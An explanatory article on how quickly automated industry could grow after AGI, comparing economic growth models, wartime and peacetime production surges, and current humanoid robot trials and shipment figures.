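# How fast robots, factories and energy supply could be scaled up, and what limits the pace

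## What is being measured, and why labour limits growth today

Physical production is the output of factories, farms, mines, building sites and power plants. The whole world economy, including services, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and so doubles every 20 to 30 years, according to Open Philanthropy's 2021 *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. A few economists, and lately some AI researchers, have asked how much faster production could expand if machines took over the work people now do, including building more machines. Their answers range from a doubling every few days or weeks to hardly any change from today's pace.

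Which answer is right matters for both living standards and military power. Damon Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. A tenfold increase would take about 77 years at 3% annual growth, but a little over three years if production doubled every year. Factories also make weapons. If two rival countries followed the same path of annual doubling, the one that started two years earlier would have four times the other's industrial output.

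### Capital, wear and doubling times

A country's capital stock is the total money value of the machines, buildings, power lines and roads it uses to make things. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, the first post in the technical series behind Binder's essay, estimates the US capital stock at about $34 trillion. Private firms hold $27 trillion of that, and the rest is public infrastructure such as highways, water systems and publicly owned electric utilities.

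How much output the capital stock yields depends on capital intensity, the value of capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. A power company needs far more capital per dollar of sales than a machine shop. In 2022, US manufacturing used about two dollars of physical capital for each dollar of value it added, according to figures in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. Capital intensity depends partly on utilisation, meaning how much of the time and how fully a plant runs. A factory that runs day and night gets more output from the same machines than one with a single shift, so its capital intensity is lower.

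Capital also wears out, and a country must replace what fails or retires before its capital stock can grow. The share lost each year, called depreciation, is typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for structures in Binder's US data.

An example with invented round numbers shows how these quantities fit together. Take an economy that needs $2 of capital for each $1 of yearly output and loses 7% of its capital a year. Out of each dollar of output, people consume 80 cents and invest 20. Wear on $2 of capital costs 14 cents, which leaves 6 cents for expansion, and 6 cents added to $2 is growth of 3%. In general:

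growth rate = (share of output invested ÷ capital intensity) − depreciation

If the same economy could somehow reinvest everything, the formula would give 1 ÷ 2 − 0.07, or 43% a year.

Growth rates of that size are easier to grasp as doubling times. If a quantity grows continuously at a rate g, its doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g.

| Continuous growth rate | Doubling time | Size after one year (start = 1) | Size after ten years |
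|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 23 years | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| 25% a year | 2.8 years | 1.28 | 12 |
| 50% a year | 1.4 years (17 months) | 1.65 | 148 |
| 100% a year | 0.69 years (8 months) | 2.72 | 22,000 |

With continuous growth, each addition starts to contribute immediately rather than at the end of the year. A continuous rate of 100% a year therefore multiplies a quantity by 2.72 in twelve months rather than by two, and an economy that doubles once a year has a continuous rate of 69%. At 3% a year, continuous and annual compounding give almost the same result.

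### Why more machines are not enough

The 43% in the example depends on the unstated assumption that capital intensity stays at $2 however large the capital stock becomes. This assumption fails when production depends on human workers. A haulage firm with fifty drivers gains almost nothing from its hundredth lorry, and a second car plant would stand empty in a town with only enough workers for one.

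Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of labour and capital into an amount of output. The economist Robin Hanson used one in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). With his illustrative numbers, a country that doubles all its capital other than computers, while its workforce and technology stay the same, gets only 41% more output. In the example above, because output rises less than capital, each dollar of output now needs $2.83 of capital. Wear on that capital comes to 20 cents, which is all the country invests, so growth stops.

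Actual economies keep growing because their workforces expand slightly and their technology improves. Building more factories does little to speed up either. A new worker takes most of two decades to raise and train.

The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, as Binder notes, and most of what it reinvests goes to replacing worn-out capital. He attributes this to a lack of workers to staff extra factories and use the tools they made. That is surely part of the reason, but people also consume because they want houses, meals and medical care. They would still want these things if automation ended the shortage of workers, so it would remove only one of the reasons for low investment.

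Most of the fast estimates, however, assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every task needed to produce more machines. The workforce then becomes part of the capital stock, because robots and computer chips are manufactured goods, and a country short of workers can build more. If machines, workers and power plants all double, output doubles too. Capital intensity stays the same, so investment no longer runs into diminishing returns. This growth needs no further inventions, and robots do not have to replace doctors or babysitters, whose work does not help to build factories.

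The condition is demanding. Binder argues that it could be met through artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, and that such an AI could also control robots. He adds that current systems are not close to AGI.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A claim that "the economy could double every year" may answer any of three questions.

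One question about production methods is how fast an economy can steadily grow if it reinvests all its output. The fastest such rate is called the maximum growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate. It applies to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods, with a lot of machinery, metal and construction and very few restaurants.

A separate question is how long today's economy would need to reach its maximum growth rate. It starts with the wrong mix of capital for growing that fast, and new capital takes time to build before it can produce anything. Even if a country's maximum growth rate would double its economy every year, the first doubling could still take several years.

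Growth could be slower than is physically possible, because the pace also depends on what people, firms and states permit. They decide how much to consume, which building permits to grant and whether to allow robots into a given trade. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that if robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies breed, industry might grow at a similar rate. The paper declines to predict such growth, because industry is subject to planning approval and property rights, which do not constrain fruit flies.

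Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of roughly one doubling a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, he estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take about four years. He thinks regulation would slow the build-out but that some country would always allow it. These answers are not equally well supported. Most of the numbers behind the maximum rate come from government statistics, although the cost of robot labour has to be assumed. The four-year estimate also relies on a model in which a planner directs all investment, which no real economy has. His view on regulation is a forecast of how governments would behave in a situation that none has faced. When Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that the analyses show such growth is possible but give very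 little indication of how likely it is.

Doubling times also depend on what is being counted. In Binder's transition model, the number of robots goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while electricity output in the same scenario takes about four years to double. Binder measures physical output rather than GDP because GDP depends on prices, which would change radically if machines made nearly everything. Hanson's figures are for total world product. Some estimates count only robots, either the number in existence or the number made in a year.

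### How the question developed

John von Neumann published a model of an expanding economy in German in 1937, translated into English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). In the model, goods are made from other goods. Steel goes into machines, for example, and machines make steel. Given the inputs and outputs of each production process, von Neumann looked for the mix of processes in which every good grows at the same rate, and for the highest such rate. If steel output can rise by 60% a year and electricity output by only 20%, it makes sense to move resources from steel to electricity until both grow at the same rate. The model let labour expand without limit along with everything else, which was a poor description of any economy in 1937 but is close to what full automation would mean.

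Wassily Leontief supplied the data through the input-output table, which he developed in the 1930s. It shows how much each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity, ore and machining needed for aluminium, and the aluminium needed for aircraft. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project American steel requirements for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners adopted the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

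Hanson's 2001 paper added machine workers to an ordinary growth model and let their number rise as fast as demand required. In his numerical example, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, so world product doubles in 18 months instead of 16 years. Hanson called his parameters conservative, though he also assumed that capital never wears out and that new capital starts work immediately. Most of the speed comes from his assumption that the price of computers halves every two years. If that price is held constant in his formula, the economy with machine workers grows at about 4.3%, no faster than the ordinary economy he started with. This is because he assumed diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling the workers, machines and computers gives less than twice the output. Binder's method assumes that doubling the inputs exactly doubles output, and it yields fast growth without any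 technical progress. The two doubling times are fairly close, but they do little to confirm each other because the methods rest on different assumptions.

In a June 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman, a researcher who had advised on Open Philanthropy's work on AI progress, focused on physical copying rather than wages and prices. He asked how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce another set of the same size. This differs from the time a robot needs to earn back its price. A $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of work a year pays for itself in months. But doubling the whole system in a year also requires building the factories, and owners who normally spread a factory's cost over ten years would have to recover most of it in one. Shulman expected cheaper production to offset this, and he estimated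 that the number of robots would double in under a year at first and in months later on.

In May 2025, Forethought named this subject the "industrial explosion", meaning self-reinforcing growth in which automated factories build more and better automated factories. In a note it labelled rough, Forethought puts the initial doubling time for robots at around a year in the main text and at "a few years" near the end of the appendix. It treats a doubling time of days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robot numbers could eventually grow.

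In April 2026, two researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, addressed the narrower question of how fast robot production could grow with ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, mostly set aside robots that build robots. They looked at past demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in how much of a product buyers or governments want, such as wartime orders for tanks. They concluded that a shock of that size could double the yearly output of established robot types, such as robotic arms and drones, every 10 to 16 months. This estimate applies to a single industry that can draw workers and parts from the rest of a human economy, which an economy doubling as a whole could not do.

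In his 2026 series and essay, Binder combined von Neumann's calculation with modern American input-output tables. His result of about a year matches Forethought's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Binder and a colleague suggested the main one of Forethought's two methods. That method compares a factory's yearly output with the value of its capital.

Forecasts vary much more outside this circle. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Trammell and Korinek's survey of growth models, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, lists outcomes that standard theory allows, including a fall in the growth rate, a permanent rise and a continuous acceleration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* takes an unusual middle position, predicting an intelligence explosion and a radically different future,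 but growth rates that differ by orders of magnitude from those forecast by explosive-growth theorists.

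## How fast industries have grown in the past

Past industries that had to grow quickly provide one check on forecasts this far apart. Denain and Rivière gathered six cases in which war suddenly raised demand for a manufactured product. For each, they estimated an annual multiplier, which is one year's output divided by the previous year's. A multiplier of 1.25 means output grows 25% a year, and 2 means it doubles every year. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

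| Case | Multiplier before the shock | Multiplier after | Ratio of the two | Doubling time after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 | 5 months |
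| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 | 16 months |

(FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small craft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.)

Denain and Rivière conclude that in the most comparable cases a shock raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Four of the six cases fall within that range, while rubber is far above it and drones are below it. Excluding rubber is reasonable, because an industry that starts from almost nothing can have nearly any growth rate. Excluding drones is harder to justify, because the report's own summary cites them as an example of the range. Across all six cases, the range is 1.2 to 4.7.

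Denain and Rivière's drone multiplier of 1.32 a year also conflicts with their statement that FPV output rose from artisan workshops to more than two million a year, which growth at that rate could not achieve in a few years. *Industrial scaling*, a web page on Ukraine's drone industry and a weaker source than an official count, puts Ukrainian production at a few thousand in 2022, over two million in 2024 and four million in 2025, so output grew more than tenfold a year and then doubled. The 1.32 is close to the growth rate of the world market for drones of every kind, so it may describe that market rather than the wartime surge.

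Multiplying an industry's current growth by 1.4 or 2.2, as Denain and Rivière do in their robot forecasts, is also questionable because it assumes that a shock scales up the existing trend. But shell and rubber production were both flat before their shocks, and afterwards one grew by 70% a year and the other by 365%. The annual growth rates after the shock are safer to use. Excluding the doubtful drone figure, they correspond to doubling times of roughly 5 to 16 months.

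### American aircraft, 1938 to 1945

The official history of the US Army Air Forces covers the aircraft programme in two chapters, *Expansion of Aircraft Production* and *The Production Record*. In 1938 American firms built fewer than 4,000 planes, civil and military together. Skilled mechanics assembled each one from the floor up, adjusting the parts as they went. In 1944 the country made more than 96,000 military planes. These were also much bigger, so total weight is a better measure of the work than the number of planes. It rose 45-fold between 1940 and 1944, an average of 2.6-fold a year.

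American aircraft production began expanding before the United States was at war, largely with foreign money. Britain and France began ordering American planes in 1938 and paid for extensions to the factories. The floor space of airframe, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet at the start of 1939 to 25.5 million two years later. According to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, these orders brought the peak of American output forward by as much as a year.

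The US government's own orders then stalled. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, and in June Congress cut the profit it allowed on aircraft contracts from 12% of cost to 8%. Manufacturers refused to sign. They also worried about being left with surplus factories, because they had to deduct the cost of a new plant over 16 to 20 years and the emergency might end much sooner. Seven weeks after Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In October Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and let firms deduct the cost of emergency plants over five years. Many companies and banks still thought the risk too high, so the government usually built the factories itself and leased them to private operators. It supplied 89% of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945.

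When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-plane plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war therefore relied on older plants, which had been greatly enlarged. William Knudsen, the General Motors president who joined the government to organise production, had allowed 18 months to get the tools in place and another 18 to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*. He also blamed expansion for a fall in aircraft exports. Before the US entered the war, Time magazine reported his explanation that manufacturers were so busy adding capacity that they were neglecting current output.

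Car companies took on a large share of the work of building bombers, especially the engines, but they did much of it in new buildings rather than in the converted car factories that popular accounts describe. Chrysler's Dodge division ran an engine plant in Chicago with as much floor space as the entire American aircraft-engine industry had in January 1941.

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was also new. Workers started clearing the site in 1941, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Detroit Went from Motor City to the Arsenal of Democracy*, and the first B-24 heavy bomber came out in September 1942. Ford set up a complete assembly line from the outset but found that car-making methods did not transfer easily to airframes. It started production later than most other airframe makers and needed more of their help than it had planned. Housing was so scarce that workers camped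 near the plant, and monthly quit rates reached 50%. By 1944 Willow Run was the industry's leading example of mass production, and it had built more than 8,600 bombers by the end of the war.

The constraints on production changed as the programme grew. Machine tools were scarce from 1940 to 1942, and one bomber plant in Omaha had only half its tools on the day all of them were due. Aluminium shortages were the main complaint until the summer of 1943. Experienced managers were scarce throughout, because the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each in 1938 to more than 100,000 in 1943. Employment in the whole industry, including suppliers, rose from perhaps 100,000 in January 1940 to almost 2.1 million in December 1943. Because of turnover, manufacturers in 1942 had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added to their workforce.

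Better methods accounted for part of the growth in aircraft production. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) found that from January 1942 onwards, the number of planes produced rose about 3.5-fold while hours worked and floor space rose about 2.5-fold. At Boeing's Seattle plant, the labour needed to build a B-17 bomber fell from 35,400 hours to 18,600 in a year. To estimate how demand affected productivity, Ilzetzki used shifts in military strategy, such as a turn from fighters to bombers, that changed a plant's orders for reasons unrelated to its efficiency. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. The gains were largest in plants already running close to capacity, which had the most to gain from better methods.

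Across manufacturing as a whole, though, total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) fell by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, according to Field (2023), *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*. Factories had switched to products they had little experience making, and shortages led firms to hoard materials and left plants idle for stretches. The two findings are compatible because Ilzetzki followed production lines that were already making aircraft, while Field's totals include the productivity lost in switching products. A crash programme to build unfamiliar machines would probably also lose productivity at first and gain from practice later.

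### What the state did that a market would not

A rich enough private buyer could have paid for the aircraft plants, and Britain and France, as foreign customers, had already paid for some. Other measures needed a government's authority. After Pearl Harbor, Washington sharply cut production for civilian consumers, and small firms that had preferred their ordinary customers had little choice but to take war work. From 1943 the Controlled Materials Plan rationed steel, copper and aluminium among all military programmes. Officials pooled machine tools and assigned them to the plants that needed them. They also got rival companies to build each other's designs. Douglas and Vega made Boeing's B-17, and Ford and Douglas made parts or complete versions of Consolidated's B-24. Established suppliers often resisted the newcomers, and one propeller maker told the Air Corps that it wanted to keep its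 monopoly.

In peacetime, high prices do some of what the government did during wartime mobilization. A boom in robots would attract capital, and suppliers would sell to whoever paid most. But the boom would not force a gearbox maker to give its drawings to a competitor, or stop car buyers from bidding for the same steel. However, the worst delay of 1940 came from Congress's limit on profits, which a private buyer would not have imposed.

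Synthetic rubber needed even more direction, because the United States had hardly any industry to expand. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut the country off from most of its natural rubber. Chemists already knew how to make a substitute from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, and German plants had produced it in the 1930s, so the main task was to build plants. The government financed them, and rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them, shared their patents and used a common recipe. The government also backed two ways of making butadiene, from petroleum and from grain alcohol, rather than wait to learn which was better.

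Even so, as Denain and Rivière point out, the industry took four years to build. Output grew by a factor of 4.65 a year for three years, a hundredfold increase in total, but it started from almost nothing and only reached about the amount of rubber the country had used before the war.

### Growth without a world war

Western governments have wanted far more artillery shells since 2022, but their economies have stayed on a peacetime footing, and output has grown more slowly than in any of the Second World War cases. Years of buying at the lowest price had left American contractors dependent on single suppliers or plants, so new orders at first lengthened the backlog.

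Ukraine's production of small drones grew much faster because workshops could assemble them without purpose-built factories. This only works while someone else mass-produces the parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that American mass production of autonomous drones would need alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives do not yet exist.

Chinese solar manufacturing is the obvious peacetime success. According to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, module output rose from about 11 gigawatts in 2010 to about 500 in 2023. This roughly 45-fold increase matches that of American aircraft output by weight, but it took thirteen years instead of four. Output grew by an average of 34% a year, doubling about every two years and four months. Private firms did most of the building, with cheap credit and land from local governments, and falling prices kept attracting new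 buyers. Growth slowed in 2024, when factories could make far more panels than the world was buying and many producers were selling at a loss.

France expanded nuclear power quickly in peacetime, even though reactors are large and slow to build. After the oil shock of 1973, the government committed to a long series of standardised reactors, with one utility ordering them and one main firm supplying them. International Energy Agency statistics show that nuclear output rose from about 15 terawatt-hours in 1973 to more than 310 in 1990, doubling on average in slightly less than four years. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under a tenth to about three-quarters over the same period. Arnulf Grubler's *The Costs of the French Nuclear Scale-up* (2010) found that real construction costs per unit of capacity rose as the programme went on, despite the builders' growing experience.

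A new machine can spread slowly if its users have to rebuild their workplaces around it. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. In a steam-powered mill, one large engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners at first just replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor, which let managers arrange the floor to suit the flow of work and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. That usually required a new factory while the old one was still profitable. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of mechanical power in American factories in 1899, seventeen years after Edison opened his first central power stations, and took about two more decades to reach half.

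Whole energy systems have taken longer still to change, and bigger systems have tended to take longer than smaller ones. Vaclav Smil, who studies the history of energy use, shows in *Energy Transitions* (2010) that coal went from about 5% of world energy supply around 1840 to half around 1900. Grubler, Charlie Wilson and Gregory Nemet (2016), in *Apples, Oranges, and Consistent Comparisons of the Temporal Dynamics of Energy Transitions*, argue that many transitions look quick because of what people choose to measure. The measurement may start after the long early period in which engineers experiment and fail, or cover one small country that adopted a technology others had already perfected.

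These histories mostly concern a new technology's share of a market, which rises slowly when old equipment still works. An economy that is adding machines does not have to wait for the old ones to wear out. Smil's sixty-year figure is therefore weak evidence about how fast robots could multiply, and somewhat better evidence about how long they would take to displace existing ways of working.

### How far the record carries over

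The fastest rates in this history all belong to industries that were small when they started. American aircraft procurement peaked at about 10% of the country's pre-war GDP, according to Ilzetzki, and three more doublings would have taken it to 80%. The programme could grow so fast because it drew workers, metal and managers from the rest of the economy. The economy as a whole grew far more slowly. On the official figures, real US GDP rose by about 90% in the five years from 1939 to 1944. Even that growth followed an unusually good decade for productive capacity, and Coolidge Review's *The Great Depression’s Hidden Economic Miracle* argues that the rise in potential output in the 1930s was part of the reason the country met its wartime targets. Applying the aircraft multiplier to an entire economy is therefore much too optimistic.

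The choice of cases also makes past growth look faster than it typically was. People remember fighters, tanks and rubber because those programmes worked. But the Army Air Forces also spent more than $23 million on a New Orleans factory for Higgins Aircraft that finished two transport planes before the war ended. The Army Air Forces' attempts to save aluminium by building planes from steel and wood had little success. Growth rates for all the products that governments urgently wanted more of would have a lower average, and probably a much wider spread, than those for the famous successes.

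History may be too pessimistic a guide to future growth, because the wartime booms ended for lack of demand. Aircraft output stopped growing because the military had enough planes. In 1944 the United States could have made more munitions than it did, and it cut its aircraft programme during the year. Employment in the main aircraft plants then fell from about 1.23 million in July 1945 to 500,000 in August. We therefore don't know how long output could have kept doubling if demand had continued. The prospect of peace also slowed the start of the boom, because it made manufacturers unwilling to build plants with their own money in 1940. Firms that expected decades of demand for robots would have less to fear, although the Chinese solar industry shows that they could still build too much.

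None of these industries had machines that could replace its workforce, which is the biggest reason to expect that a fully automated build-out could beat the record. Aircraft makers had to find and train two million people, many of whom soon left, and they never had enough managers. Field explains in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that most of what they learned applied to particular products and lost its value when the country stopped making them. Software trained to run one bomber plant could have run the next one immediately.

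It is less clear how much time this would have saved. In the first two years, shortages of buildings, machine tools and aluminium held up the programme. More labour would have helped to make all three, but only through plants that had to be built first.

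## Robots: what they can do and how many can be built

Even today's robots could not do most of the work in a wartime aircraft plant, so they would have done little to ease its labour shortage. Factories have used robot arms for more than half a century, but engineers have to program each movement in advance and usually arrange the production line around the arm. Newer robots run AI models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, so in principle one machine can learn many jobs. Much of the recent investment has gone into humanoids, which have two arms and a roughly human shape. Car makers are interested in them because most car plants suit human workers, and rebuilding a plant for ordinary automation often costs more than the robots themselves, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

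### What robots do in factories now

One of the longest published trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. A humanoid from the Californian company Figure picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. This was the robot's only task, and BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. The trial is good evidence of the robot's endurance but little evidence of how its speed compares with a worker's, because car makers almost never publish how long a worker takes to do the same job, as Centrum.cz notes.

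In a Chinese trial, 15 humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts into machines at ZhaoFeng Mechanical, which makes wheel-hub bearings. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, they succeed more than 98% of the time but take 35 to 40 seconds per part, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed robot arm. The argument for humanoids is that smaller factories often switch products, and fixed arms don't adapt easily. Even so, the humanoids needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

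At a 98% success rate, each robot would fail once in 50 attempts, or about every half hour, and a person looking after all 15 would have to deal with a failure every two minutes. The robots also worked for only about 70 hours each in a year. They handled 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours, which must be the total for the whole group, because a single robot could load that many parts in under 700 hours. A skilled worker could have loaded them all in 250 hours, or a little over six weeks.

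Robots have done better on some fixed, repetitive jobs. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), PIABOT Robotics reports that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks at an electronics plant in eight hours without an error. On a line making seat-belt components, a G2's best time for tapping holes was 12.9 seconds, while a worker took about 18.

Cloth is harder to handle than metal because too much force distorts it and too little lets it slip. Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing automation, told Xinhua that its robots separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate for one product and one type of cloth. It estimated that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. Six weeks earlier, Aitu's chief executive had said in 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) that the robot was 20–30% as efficient as a worker.

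Those two claims are hard to reconcile at current prices. *Embodied AI* (2026), a report from the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, uses a labour cost of 80,000 yuan a year for a Chinese worker and puts the average price of a Chinese industrial humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. A robot working three shifts at a quarter of a worker's pace would save 60,000 yuan a year, so it would have to cost about 90,000 yuan to pay for itself in 18 months. Aitu's robot may be unusually cheap, or Aitu may be assuming that the robot will get faster.

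Binder's calculation is more favourable. He reckons that a $30,000 robot doing the work of one $30-an-hour employee around the clock would pay for itself in about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. At the pace of the ZhaoFeng robots, it would need 2,500 hours, still only 15 weeks. But if the robot worked just 70 hours a year, those 2,500 hours would take about 35 years. Keeping a robot busy and in working order therefore matters much more than making it as fast as a person.

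Most humanoid robots do not work in factories. The market-research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, of which more than 60% went into entertainment, research and the recording of training data (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. In December 2026 a Counterpoint analyst still described factory and warehouse projects as proofs of concept (IT之家, *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026).

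AgiBot, the largest maker, has suggested measuring useful work instead of shipments. Its measure multiplies the number of active robots by the hours they work without help and by their efficiency against a benchmark for the task (PYMNTS, *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*). This figure would be far more informative than shipment counts if makers published it.

### Hands, control and durability

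Roboticists disagree about what holds robots back. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, attributes much of the problem to touch. He argues that engineers do not yet have sensors that can record what a skilled hand feels, so AI models have no suitable data to learn from. Clara Collier summarises his view this way in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Cotra and Lee that she led for the magazine Asterisk. She adds that other sensors might compensate, as lidar and radar do for self-driving cars whose cameras are worse than human eyes.

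Binder replies that robot bodies have been good enough for decades and have lacked only a competent controller. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. He also expects factories to adapt their tools to robots, for example by mounting a drill on a robot's arm so that the robot doesn't need fingers to squeeze the trigger.

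Figure's tests in 30 unfamiliar homes support Binder's view. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The success rate was 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour and 56% for one trained with it, Market Business News reports. Figure kept the other training conditions the same, so the gain came from better control. Figure ran the tests itself, though, and robots using the better model still failed nearly half the time.

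The history of remote control is weaker evidence. It shows that a machine can do skilled work, but Binder himself says people found remote control worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Perhaps that was because the owner had to pay for both a machine and an operator, in which case AI would remove the obstacle by replacing the operator. But if remote manipulators were also slow and delicate, AI control would solve only part of the problem.

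Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, is mainly concerned about durability in his exchange with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR. He says a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades. He once saw Starship delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, supervision and thin profit margins slowed the expansion.

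Cotra asked Lee whether forecasters should extrapolate once robot production is doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs would then fall predictably, but he did not think reliability would improve on a similar schedule. Waymo's driving software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, he said, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

Cotra and Lee differ widely on when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their robots could run and expand the mines, factories and power plants they depend on without any people. Cotra thinks this will probably happen within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree partly about unwritten know-how. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the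 factories, even with all the textbooks and machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on that know-how because automating the work would be so profitable.

Lee is much less pessimistic about robot numbers alone than these figures suggest. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, output would have to double about every nine months to build 100 million in ten years, or about every 15 months to build a billion in twenty years. These rates are close to the ones Denain and Rivière derive from wartime industries. Much of his disagreement with the optimists is therefore about when the prototype will arrive.

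Lee also conceded that robots might not need to be so capable. Cheap, reliable machines with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. He said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong.

### How many robots companies make

That number is rising fast. Denain and Rivière estimated 2025 output for five types of robot and the doubling time implied by the trend since 2022.

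| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months (about 8 years) |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

They give little weight to the humanoid trend because it started from a few hundred machines and most buyers wanted them for research or publicity. They trust the quadruped trend more, since customers use robot dogs for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have also brought the price of a basic quadruped down to about $1,600, more than 90% below the prices of the American pioneer Boston Dynamics.

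Humanoid robot output continued to grow quickly in 2026, though somewhat more slowly than before. According to Counterpoint figures reported by IT之家, more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure and implies a doubling time of about seven months.

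The exact numbers are uncertain. For 2025, Gizmochina (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate of about 16,000 humanoids, while CGTN (2026) gives a world total of about 13,000. The counts for the first half of 2026 differ more. Smart Analytics Global found 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed more than 30,000 from Chinese firms alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The growth rate is less uncertain than the totals, and Smart Analytics Global's figures imply a doubling time of a little over six months.

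Ordinary industrial robots are a much bigger business than humanoids, but one that is growing far more slowly. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, up 11% from the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029. At that rate, annual installations would take more than nine years to double. All the humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 come to about 1% of the five million industrial robots already at work. Professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, are growing faster than industrial robots but more slowly than humanoids. Shipments rose 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the federation's *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

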